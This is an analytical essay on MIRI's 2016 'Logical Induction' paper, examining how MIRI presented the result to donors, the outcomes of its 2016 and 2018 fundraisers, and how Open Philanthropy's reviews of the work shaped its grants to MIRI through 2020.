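The proof largely answers the question of soundness, but checking it takes a long time because the paper and its appendices run to more than 120 pages. MIRI warned on publication that there were "undoubtedly still a number of bugs" and asked readers to report them. Its list of publications shows three revised versions by December 2017.

The result is new in that one computable method learns logical relations and frequencies together, ahead of the proofs. MIRI did not know how to do this in April 2016. Earlier methods had already achieved coherence in the limit, and in 2012 Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had turned the use of a betting market to combine forecasts into a learning algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues present their result as an extension of that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

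The proof also settles part of the question of clarification. It shows that twelve of the properties on the paper's list can hold together, although some other combinations are provably impossible. It also replaces the vague request for reasonable probabilities with an exact condition that people can study, vary and criticise. Whether that condition captures good reasoning is still open. A reasoner can satisfy it even if its probabilities are nonsense for the first billion days. A careful human mathematician neither satisfies nor violates it, because the condition concerns an infinite sequence of days and a human reasons for only finitely many. Someone could accept the proof and still think that the confusion about limited reasoners is mostly about what happens before the limit.

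## How MIRI presented the result to donors

MIRI announced logical induction on 12 September 2016 and opened its only fundraiser of the year four days later. Few donors could work through the paper's more than 120 pages of mathematics before deciding what to give, so most had to rely on shorter accounts. MIRI's own accounts ranged from a long, heavily qualified post to a single sentence without qualifications.

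### The announcement

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and one of the paper's five authors, wrote the announcement. He called the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical" and described it as a counterpart to Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff had given an ideal method for handling uncertainty about observations but not about mathematics, and Soares wrote that logical induction "closes this gap".

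The comparison is fair in that both methods are ideals that nobody expects to use directly. But Solomonoff induction has bounded error, while the logical induction criterion sets no such bound, so logical induction closes the gap only for a reasoner that can wait indefinitely.

Soares listed nine properties of logical inductors, warned that his descriptions were "all quite vague", and referred readers to the paper for the exact statements. Most of the descriptions match the theorems well. For example, he claimed a probability of about 10 per cent for a distant digit of pi only if the digit is hard to predict, and calibration only if the frequency of truths converges.

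He said much less about time. His opening example was a reasoner waiting for proofs of claims such as the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He said the algorithm gives provable conjectures high probabilities "long before the proofs can be produced". A donor could easily conclude that a logical inductor would soon give a useful probability for the abc conjecture, but the theorem does not guarantee this for any single conjecture.

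Soares saw "a good chance" that the framework would open new lines of study in decision theory, game theory and the foundations of mathematics, but he was only "cautiously optimistic" that it would help with aligning AI. In his example, an AI system learns what people want by watching what they do, and it sees someone make an unforced losing move in chess. If the system assumes that people see every consequence of what they know, it may conclude that the player wanted to lose. A logical inductor could give it a better model of the player, as someone who knows the rules but hasn't worked out where the move leads. This was an idea for later research, and none of the paper's theorems is about learning preferences.

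### The autumn appeals

When the fundraiser opened, MIRI (2016) listed other news of the year, such as new safety research by academics and by staff at Google and OpenAI, and then named three developments from the previous three weeks. Logical induction came first, ahead of a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and the launch of an AI safety research centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. MIRI described logical induction in one sentence, as a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to conjectures "in a way that outpaces deduction". It did not repeat that the algorithm was impractical.

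In the post, MIRI set a basic target of $750,000 and two higher ones, $1 million and $1.25 million. It had seven research staff and eventually wanted between 13 and 17. The only further spending on logical induction it mentioned was that, if it reached the higher targets, it might pay more outside researchers to do early work on the subject. It also reported that a new machine learning agenda would take up about half of its research time, so a donor who gave because of logical induction was supporting an organisation that planned to spend only the other half of that time on agent foundations.

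MIRI gave the paper more prominence in October. Its *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) called the paper "our big announcement this month". MIRI also wrote a longer appeal for the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. The appeal put the paper at the top of MIRI's news and linked to discussions of it on two mathematics blogs.

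In the same appeal, Soares told donors why he thought such research was needed. He believed that only a small fraction of the vast range of possible designs for an AI system smarter than people could be aligned. He thought developers would probably fail to find one of these designs unless they had a principled understanding of how their systems reason. MIRI aimed to supply ideas that would draw other researchers towards the designs that could be aligned.

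Logical induction supports one step of this argument by showing that MIRI could find a principled account of one kind of reasoning that had lacked one. The result does not show that AI developers would use the account, or that designs based on it would be easier to align. Soares acknowledged "a number of outstanding questions" about how much the formalism could contribute to a general theory of reasoning with limited resources.

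Andrew Critch, another of the paper's authors, spoke about logical induction at the 2016 effective altruism conference EA Global in San Francisco. He discussed what an ideal method should achieve and what this implies about the things a very powerful AI system could learn. The talk's title described the work as progress in AI alignment, a stronger claim than the cautious optimism of the announcement.

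### Answers to donors' questions

On 12 October, several MIRI staff answered questions from the public on the EA Forum. In this session, *Ask MIRI Anything*, MIRI (2016) made both its boldest and its most modest claim for logical induction.

The bold claim concerned a list of five open problems that Soares had given in a similar session a year earlier:

- reasoning well about logical uncertainty in the long run;
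- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of goals;
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

He had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He now said logical induction was serious progress on two, and perhaps three. He added that he had warned in February 2016 that he would lose confidence in MIRI's approach if five years passed without results of this calibre.

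This is better evidence than a success that MIRI picked afterwards, because Soares had named the problems before anyone had solved them and said what would count as failure. But he was also the judge of whether the progress was serious. Logical induction clearly addresses the first problem on the list, but its relevance to the others is more debatable.

Soares made the modest claim when a questioner asked how the paper had changed MIRI's strategy. He said it had raised his confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions but had hardly changed his plans, partly because "it isn't that big a result". He called it one step towards understanding good reasoning, "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level", and not terribly useful in isolation. The two claims are compatible, since a result can be a large advance on a list of mathematical problems but a small one in safety. A donor who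 read only the first answer would still have formed a very different impression from one who read only the second.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, also an author of the paper, was more enthusiastic. He called logical induction "a large step forward" and said that it was already giving preliminary insights into decision theory. Researchers could now write down models of agents that used logical inductors to predict the world, and in some cases these agents learned sensible beliefs about their own and other agents' actions.

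One staff member also gave a 70 per cent chance that, among machine learning researchers who found AIXI useful and spent a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40 per cent would consider it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The same person expected about half of mathematicians interested in both Bayesian probability and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to find it quite interesting. The forecaster admitted that these numbers might seem timid, but explained that people seldom find any given result very interesting.

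Someone else asked how a person with only college-level mathematics should judge MIRI's work. MIRI answered that there is no shortcut, suggested collecting many indirect signs, and offered some for and against its work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the paper was important, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it, and no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory. This was sensible advice for most donors, although it meant that their view of a mathematical result would depend largely on whom they trusted.

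### A sceptical donor's case

A sceptical reader argued in a comment under the October appeal that the signs were still too weak. MIRI had few academic publications, little involvement from industry and few endorsements from outside experts. It had heavily promoted its earlier ideas in decision theory, but little had been heard of them since. He welcomed the interest in logical induction but thought it came from bloggers already close to MIRI. He did not think this interest and MIRI's assurances could justify donations to an organisation that spent about $2 million a year. If logical induction took off as MIRI hoped, he said, the problem would probably resolve itself.

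Soares denied that MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, one of the bloggers. He also defended the two earlier papers that had each solved half of the problem of logical uncertainty. He said the proofs were easy and one had taken less than a week, but he was impressed by Garrabrant's discovery that a good reasoner needs both abilities and that the obvious ways of getting one rule out the other.

By that defence, donors should give credit for finding the right question, but whether a question is the right one is much harder to check than a proof. Logical induction is stronger evidence than the earlier papers because Garrabrant and his colleagues both posed a hard question and answered it. Even so, Soares accepted that a risk-averse donor would be "right to wait until we have clearer demonstrations of success".

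The sceptic bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. The sceptic lost, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity. The sceptic conceded that MIRI was apparently doing better than he had supposed.

### What the fundraiser raised

The fundraiser closed at the end of October with $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the basic target. It started slowly, and gifts in the final week nearly doubled the total. MIRI called it the second-largest fundraiser in its history, but it was MIRI's only one in 2016, and it raised less than MIRI's fundraisers did in 2014 (about $597,000) or 2015 (about $955,000 from two fundraisers).

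MIRI's best guess in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. Its records weakly supported this, since many people who usually gave in winter seemed to be holding off. The other possibility was a real fall in support. Soares had suggested in October that some donors might expect Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding, or might take its grant as a signal to give less. The sceptical reader thought it more likely that Open Philanthropy's mixed review had made donors less enthusiastic.

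MIRI said that unless it closed its funding gap, it would have to try out and hire new researchers much more slowly. An extra $75,000 a year would let it give about one more candidate a trial over the next 18 months. MIRI's *November 2016 Newsletter* (2016) asked supporters to spread the word, because there would be no official winter fundraiser. Gifts in November and December had closed the gap by 22 December, which fits the guess that donors were waiting.

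These figures cannot show whether logical induction brought in money, because the paper, the grant, the critical review and the change of schedule all reached donors at about the same time. If the paper did attract gifts, they were not enough to prevent a shortfall in the six weeks after publication.

### Why individual donors gave

MIRI directed undecided donors to four outside evaluations, two by Open Philanthropy staff and the others by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave to MIRI for the first time that year. He thought MIRI had become better at explaining its work, and his opinion of its approach had improved slightly, but the main change was in the rest of the field. Machine learning safety research was growing fast and lacked people more than money, while MIRI had candidates it could not afford to hire.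 He wanted the field to pursue several agendas, and MIRI's now made up a smaller share of the total.

He named a theoretical foundation for classical game theory as a result that had impressed him, and did not include logical induction among his reasons for donating. He cared less about difficult proofs than about whether MIRI was building useful theories. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before Soares and by then worked at Open Philanthropy, donated that year for similar reasons.

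The paper mattered more to a reader who was still considering a gift, partly because of it. He regarded it as the main example of MIRI's way of building theories. But he had heard little about it from researchers outside MIRI, who had not yet had time to judge the newly published theorem, so he asked one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers whether reading the paper had changed the adviser's opinion of MIRI.

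Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, argued that donors should not expect such agreement yet. She said that in a young field an idea may take years to develop from one person's intuition into work that everyone recognises as valuable, and that no work on AI safety had got that far. She saw some merit in choosing topics that will be easy to explain, since other researchers can build on the results, but she also wanted researchers to be free to pursue a promising question that might take years to become clear. Cotton-Barratt agreed. He also thought that trying to explain the foundations clearly would improve the research itself, and he suspected that MIRI did too little of it. Salamon's argument gives donors a reason to be patient, but it would apply equally to a programme that was never going to succeed.

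Hoskin made more use of the result. In the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, he tried to compare what each organisation had produced that year with what it had spent. He valued technical papers highly because they are a credible sign of quality and later work can build on them. He also asked whether anyone else would have written each paper, and MIRI did very well on this test. He called *Logical Induction* "a very impressive paper" and said that many desirable and somewhat surprising properties followed from it.

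The paper also affected how he thought about MIRI's prospects. He thought MIRI's best work that year came from people other than its founders, which suggested that it could grow without losing quality. He raised the possibility that a donor who liked logical induction should simply pay Garrabrant and ignore MIRI, but he preferred to fund organisations because this helps to keep them accountable. Both points affect how much a donor can infer from the paper, since a gift to MIRI in 2016 paid for future work by a larger team, and one excellent result by one group of authors is limited evidence about that work.

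Readers thanked Hoskin for helping them decide, but he admitted that he had not really followed the mathematics of one of the earlier papers on logical uncertainty. In a later comparison, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), he again described MIRI's work as technical, abstract and rarely applicable in the short term, and added that this made its quality hard to judge independently.

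Some accounts by others went further than MIRI's. Hoskin wrote that the paper gave researchers a model of a logical agent to work with before they had a practical implementation. This suggests that an implementation was on the way, but the paper doesn't promise one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* calls the paper "a major breakthrough in reasoning under uncertainty". This may be defensible as a description of the mathematics, but it leaves out what Soares had said about the result's limited use.

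### Deconfusion as a reason to give

MIRI introduced the word "deconfusion" in November 2018, more than two years after it published the theorem. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) used logical induction several times to explain the idea. He listed it among MIRI's past successes at deconfusion research, along with its work on decision theory and its early statements of safety problems. He also said that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors or MIRI's decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by its newer projects.

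He claimed little for the theorem itself. He wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they reason about mathematics, and he called this an interesting hint, not a full answer. In 2016 he had spoken of serious progress on two or three major problems.

He also quoted Salamon, who said that most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as inane without the concept of deconfusion. Logical induction was one of her examples. MIRI had been very excited about it and had tried to make sure it was not dangerous before releasing it, although it contained "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all". She thought the excitement made sense only if the aim was to remove confusion.

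In 2013 MIRI recommended mathematics partly because outsiders could check it. Salamon says that anyone who judges logical induction by the amount of mathematics in it will miss the point, and that what matters is how much it clarifies people's thinking. This changes what the paper is supposed to show, because no proof can establish that kind of benefit.

MIRI's name for this aim was new in 2018, but it had already described the method in its 2016 question session. It said then that its ideal researcher takes a thorny philosophical problem and turns parts of it into mathematics, and it gave logical uncertainty as the example. MIRI therefore did not invent the aim in 2018 to defend an old result. Still, Soares's list of five problems is a better test than the later list of successes, because he wrote it before the result existed.

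MIRI had decided to keep new results private by default, and Soares said in the 2018 post that it would not share the technical details of its new projects any time soon. He admitted that outsiders would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with few concrete demonstrations. Donors who wanted to see what MIRI's researchers could do therefore had to rely more on work it had already published, including logical induction.

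MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) promoted both the post and a new fundraiser, and the fundraising appeal linked to some of MIRI's recent agent foundations research. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. Several matching campaigns ran at the same time, including one in which professional poker players offered to match up to $200,000 in gifts to MIRI and a partner charity. The total is therefore no better evidence of what donors thought of deconfusion than the 2016 total was of what they thought of the theorem.

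By 2025 MIRI was offering donors a different kind of evidence. In a reply about that year's fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said that its past could do little to help outsiders evaluate its future projects, because it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. It named its recent book and the publicity around it as a partial exception, because they gave donors some evidence that it could change direction and succeed outside its usual work.

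## What the main funder's reviewers found and what it paid

In 2016, shortly before *Logical Induction* came out, Open Philanthropy consulted twelve reviewers about MIRI's research, found most of it unimpressive and granted MIRI $500,000. In 2017, after one enthusiastic review of the paper, it committed $3.75 million. The larger grant is the clearest case of the paper attracting funding, although outsiders cannot examine the review.

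### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI sent the funder five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on HOL, a formal logic used in proof-checking software. They showed how such software could reason about programs that also check proofs, as a program might need to do before installing a new version of itself.

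Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and gave each of the four papers to two of them. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours on the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's researchers. Dewey, two senior colleagues and the advisers then spent a day discussing what they had read.

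The funder asked the outside reviewers to judge how new, sound, difficult and clear a paper was, and what it added to the understanding of good reasoning. It asked only its advisers whether the work would make AI safer. MIRI (2016) mentioned in its grant announcement that all four advisers had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about safety problems in machine learning. They were well qualified to compare MIRI's approach with the main alternative, but they were also helping to develop that alternative. Their opinions were also not fully independent of one another, since one adviser added to a review after talking to other reviewers.

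Logical induction received less outside scrutiny than any other result. When the funder was commissioning outside reviews, there was no paper to send out, and MIRI wanted to keep the result confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, and each wrote a review. The funder later published nine reviews of the three finished papers, but not these two. A presentation can show why an idea is promising, but it gives listeners little chance to check a long proof. Christiano was also the adviser most optimistic about MIRI. The funder's 2016 review therefore gives outsiders almost no evidence about logical induction. The funder said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until it could read a full account. MIRI published the paper six days after announcing the grant.

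### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy reported that its internal and external reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was a notable exception, and opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. After talking to its advisers, the funder compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would be much more productive. Gregory Lewis, the sceptical reader who debated Soares under MIRI's October appeal, considered this comparison harsh because the reviewers had seen only a selection of MIRI's work.

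The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. Some thought that solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Dewey and his colleagues were still unconvinced after his 100 hours of work, and Soares later took much of the blame. Dewey had asked what particular failure an AI system would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly didn't choose problems by working back from particular failures. When Dewey wrote down his understanding partway through, Soares discovered that he had failed to get many of his own ideas across. Lewis thought a more likely explanation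 was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or doing mediocre research. He argued that if MIRI had not persuaded even Dewey, who had worked with it before, it had little hope of persuading the wider field.

Both explanations could be partly right. The misunderstandings were real, but 100 hours is far more than most researchers will spend on someone else's agenda. If a research programme is meant to influence AI developers through its ideas, its researchers need to be able to explain those ideas in less time.

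### Objections to the two earlier papers

Several of the reviewers' objections to the papers that led to logical induction also apply to logical induction itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* noted that someone who has to make a decision after a short time gets a probability from the algorithm, but no assurance that it is close to the value the algorithm will eventually settle on. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could work out how close it was. The algorithm is also extremely slow, because its running time is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

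In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to a similar complaint about speed that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He said it had started from uncomputable ideals such as Solomonoff induction and was working towards more realistic ones. He considered a doubly exponential algorithm progress because it was at least computable. Another reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by the paper, and Soares agreed. He thought neither of the two papers was compelling alone and was interested in the relationship between them.

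One of the advisers objected to judging a reasoner by what it does eventually. A system that meets the paper's standard may be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time, and it could be dangerous if it has to act before then. The adviser preferred research into whether a given system behaves reasonably as it stands, such as work on Q-learning, a popular way to train systems by reward. Q-learning tends to make a system too optimistic about the situations it may face. Researchers had recently developed a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects this bias and improves performance.

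Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He guessed that he and the advisers really disagreed about two other things. Compared with them, he thought it would be harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change what kind of advanced AI people build first. No theorem could have settled these disagreements, because neither was about logic.

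Logical induction does not answer the adviser's objection. A logical inductor's prices can be nonsense for any finite number of days, so it may also be wrongly certain when it has to act. But the adviser saw promise in MIRI's remark that its two notions of good reasoning were difficult to reconcile, and could imagine something more exciting coming of that. MIRI had already reconciled them with logical induction. When the funder was preparing to send out the papers, it listed logical induction as a secret result to be shared only with Christiano and Dewey.

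*Asymptotic Convergence* received harsher reviews. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". Soares called this review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. The other reviewer thought a specialist would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a formally correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

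The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why the paper did not use the simplest standard method, which steadily lowers the weight of forecasters who make serious errors. Soares replied that the paper's coin example was designed to make such methods fail. Soares seems to be right, and the reviewer had clearly read the paper carefully, so MIRI's unusual way of setting up problems could mislead even a diligent specialist.

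But the other outside reviewer questioned the example. The sensible forecaster who always says one half does as well as anyone could when results are averaged over all the ways the coins might land. He falls behind only when judged on how the coins actually landed. Researchers in the field usually take the average, so the reviewer was not convinced that MIRI needed a new definition of success.

The paper on HOL in Open Philanthropy's collection shows that technically strong work can have limited relevance to AI safety. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI paper he or she knew, but rated it less promising than typical safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and use logic only occasionally, and so doubted that they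 would face the problem the paper solves. None of the advisers' four published reviews rated a MIRI paper as more promising than typical safety research. An even better paper might have changed the advisers' view of MIRI's ability but not of its agenda.

### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict whether reviewers would find each paper good, bad or "meh". Soares warned that he had not thought very hard about his answers. The table shows his probabilities for the outside reviewers alongside what happened.

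| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both outside reviewers unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers critical |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Paper on HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | The one outside reviewer impressed |

He expected the advisers to rate the papers higher when judging them by MIRI's own aims. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45 per cent chance of a "good" by that standard, but only a 20 per cent chance of a "good" for its importance to AI risk. He also thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Christiano would regard the two earlier papers, taken together, as real progress on logical uncertainty.

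Soares was right about the two earlier papers, and he predicted the complaint that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications. This supports his claim that he understood how MIRI's work would look to outsiders. But he had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called that paper's result incorrect, and one reviewer wrote that its validity could not be established.

He was also too pessimistic about the paper on HOL. MIRI had warned the funder that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without a great deal of discussion, but reading the paper was enough to impress this one. Perhaps this was because the paper built on existing research, in a field where people know which problems are hard. One favourable review isn't proof, but it makes it harder to blame all the unfavourable ones on reviewers' unfamiliarity with the work.

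The choice of papers was another problem. Soares had told the funder that he counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result. He was impressed by the discovery that the obvious methods were incompatible, which neither paper contains on its own. The funder had the papers reviewed separately. Soares also thought he had warned the funder not to infer much about MIRI's output from these papers. He later concluded that the funder's staff had taken his warning to be only about the outside reviews, so each side was surprised by how the other read the results.

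MIRI had also offered a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which is about agents that must learn to predict one another. Soares gave it at least a 40 per cent chance of a "good" from an outside reviewer, far more than any paper in the table. The funder left it out because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. There were few substitutes, since MIRI had published only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Lewis still thought that not sending the papers academics would like best was a surprising mistake, because the quality of MIRI's research was one of the main doubts about the organisation.

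Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to judging the work by its difficulty, in an email that Soares published with his replies. Yudkowsky expected methods fit for use in a safe AI system to have very simple cores and to seem obvious to a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. He wrote that where MIRI's solutions looked hard, its researchers were still "flailing around". If he is right, reviewers should not have marked down *Asymptotic Convergence* for being easy, and nobody should think better of logical induction because its proof is long and ingenious.

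### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed most of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because, after its review, it believed that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support. It was less sure about the agenda's potential than about MIRI's progress, and some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable if pursued effectively.

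Most of the funder's reasons for paying anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right goals since at least 2001, when very few others were doing so, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support. The funder also credited MIRI with helping other researchers and bringing new people into the field. It wanted the field to include people who looked for ways standard approaches could go wrong. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

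Beyond its doubts about the research, the funder thought MIRI had often communicated in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It also worried that MIRI's staff had very little practical experience with machine learning.

The funder felt it could justify giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its attitude to MIRI, and said this was about what it expected to give strong academic researchers in the field. The sum therefore reflected the funder's judgement of MIRI as a whole, and it would probably have paid less for agent foundations research alone.

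The funder said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year, but it planned a deeper reassessment after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### One review and $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had planned, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, in October 2017. It gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher, whom it did not name, had given MIRI's work on logical induction a "very positive review". Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

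The funder listed three qualifications of the reviewer:

- an interest in AI safety;
- a rating as an outstanding researcher by at least one of the funder's close advisers;
- a general reputation in the machine learning community as outstanding.

The funder had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar extent and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Finding such a reviewer answered one of the doubts from 2016, about the technical quality of the research.

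But none of the three qualifications concerns mathematical logic, on which many of the paper's theorems depend. The funder also did not say how many people it had asked about the paper. A favourable answer is quite informative if it asked only one researcher, but if it asked ten and only one was enthusiastic, the opinions of the other nine matter too. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the reviewer admired the difficulty of the proofs, the clarity of the new concept or its usefulness for safety. The reviews of the earlier papers were anonymous too, but anyone can read their arguments and compare them with Soares's replies.

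The funder was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, and did not claim that the review had shown the research to be relevant. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". These positions are consistent, because someone can think that a line of research will probably fail and still fund it for the small chance of a very large benefit. One outstanding researcher's enthusiasm is a reasonable ground for believing that such a chance exists, but it is little help in estimating how large the chance is.

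Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally give a laboratory a comparable grant because of such a review alone. The review mattered as much as it did because Open Philanthropy already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, unusual perspective and history in the field, and thought that MIRI shared its values.

The size of the grant depended on MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explained that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The funder usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that no organisation depended too heavily on it. It had also made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Donors who gave to MIRI in those years therefore helped it meet that condition.

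No one can say exactly how much of the money was due to logical induction. If the funder had renewed its earlier grant at $500,000 a year, it would have paid $1.5 million over the three years. The remaining $2.25 million is roughly the combined effect of the review and the reduced worry about signalling, which the funder did not separate. The funder might also have stopped paying before the three years were over if nothing had improved its opinion of the research.

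### A bet on the funder's opinion

Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 that the funder's next review would not be more favourable, and lost. He accepted even odds in October 2016, when the paper was already public, which implies he thought an improvement had at most a 50% chance.

The bet is a useful record because both men committed themselves in advance. But it tested a forecast of one funder's opinion, which could improve while the funder's advisers still doubted that the research would help. One anonymous endorsement also only partly answered Lewis's complaint that few outside experts had endorsed MIRI, and it did not address his other complaints.

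### The grants after 2017

Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI much more. Its grants for MIRI's general support from 2016 to 2020, listed in the table, total about $14.6 million.

| Year | Amount | Period | Logical induction in the funder's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | An unpublished result still to be assessed |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One of two main reasons |
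| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Not mentioned |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Not mentioned |

In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy says it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had described them before, and left the amount to a committee that combined its members' separate judgements. It repeated this explanation almost word for word in 2020. Since the earlier explanations included the review of logical induction, the paper may have influenced the later grants, but the funder did not say so or publish the members' reasons with the grants. Because MIRI was by then keeping new results private by default, outsiders could not judge whether its recent research justified the increase.

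The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest up to then. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The funder had usually stopped at half. MIRI first reported that $1.46 million of the grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders provided that money. The rest came from the foundation Good Ventures, whose *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) records a contribution of $6,243,750.

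The 2017 grant is the only one the funder explicitly justified by logical induction, and it makes up about a quarter of the $14.6 million total. Citing the whole total as a reward for the theorem goes beyond what the funder said. The later grants show that the funder's support for MIRI continued and grew without another publicly cited result of the same kind.

### What the funder wanted from theory in 2025

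In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months and listed 21 areas of interest. The list did not include logical uncertainty, decision theory or the study of ideal reasoners. A proposal for work like MIRI's would have fitted best under conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, or under "new moonshots", meaning new agendas for aligning AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy said it would set a high bar for both and encouraged applicants who had a choice to propose work in other areas.

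The funder still wanted theory. It observed that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, and it hoped for equally principled ways to predict what AI systems will do. One of its favourite topics was how to use a trained model's internal structure to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests. It also invited theoretical work on why models generalise well in some cases and badly in others. Soares had argued in 2016 that safety would require a principled understanding of how AI systems reason. The funder now hoped for something similar, but most of the theory it asked for starts from trained neural networks, whereas MIRI had started from an ideal reasoner.

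The funder said its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well and was not meant as a ranking of what mattered most. It was also willing to fund some work outside the list. Open Philanthropy's detailed guide to the areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), now carries a note that some of its content may be outdated.

The list does fit the advisers' view in 2016 that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In 2025 the funder wrote that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and most of the work it asked for was on large language models, which are built with deep learning.

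## How mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers received it

Within a month of the paper's publication, two academic blogs had discussed logical induction, and MIRI was pointing donors to both. The value of these discussions as evidence depends on what each person said, because a reader can find a paper interesting without thinking it correct, or praise it without using it.

### Aaronson's paragraph

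The best-known endorsement is a paragraph in Aaronson's (2016) news round-up, *Stuff That's Happened*. He called the paper "major" and described its framework as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures", but said he could not do it justice in the space. He hoped it would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, theoretical computer scientists, AI researchers and economists.

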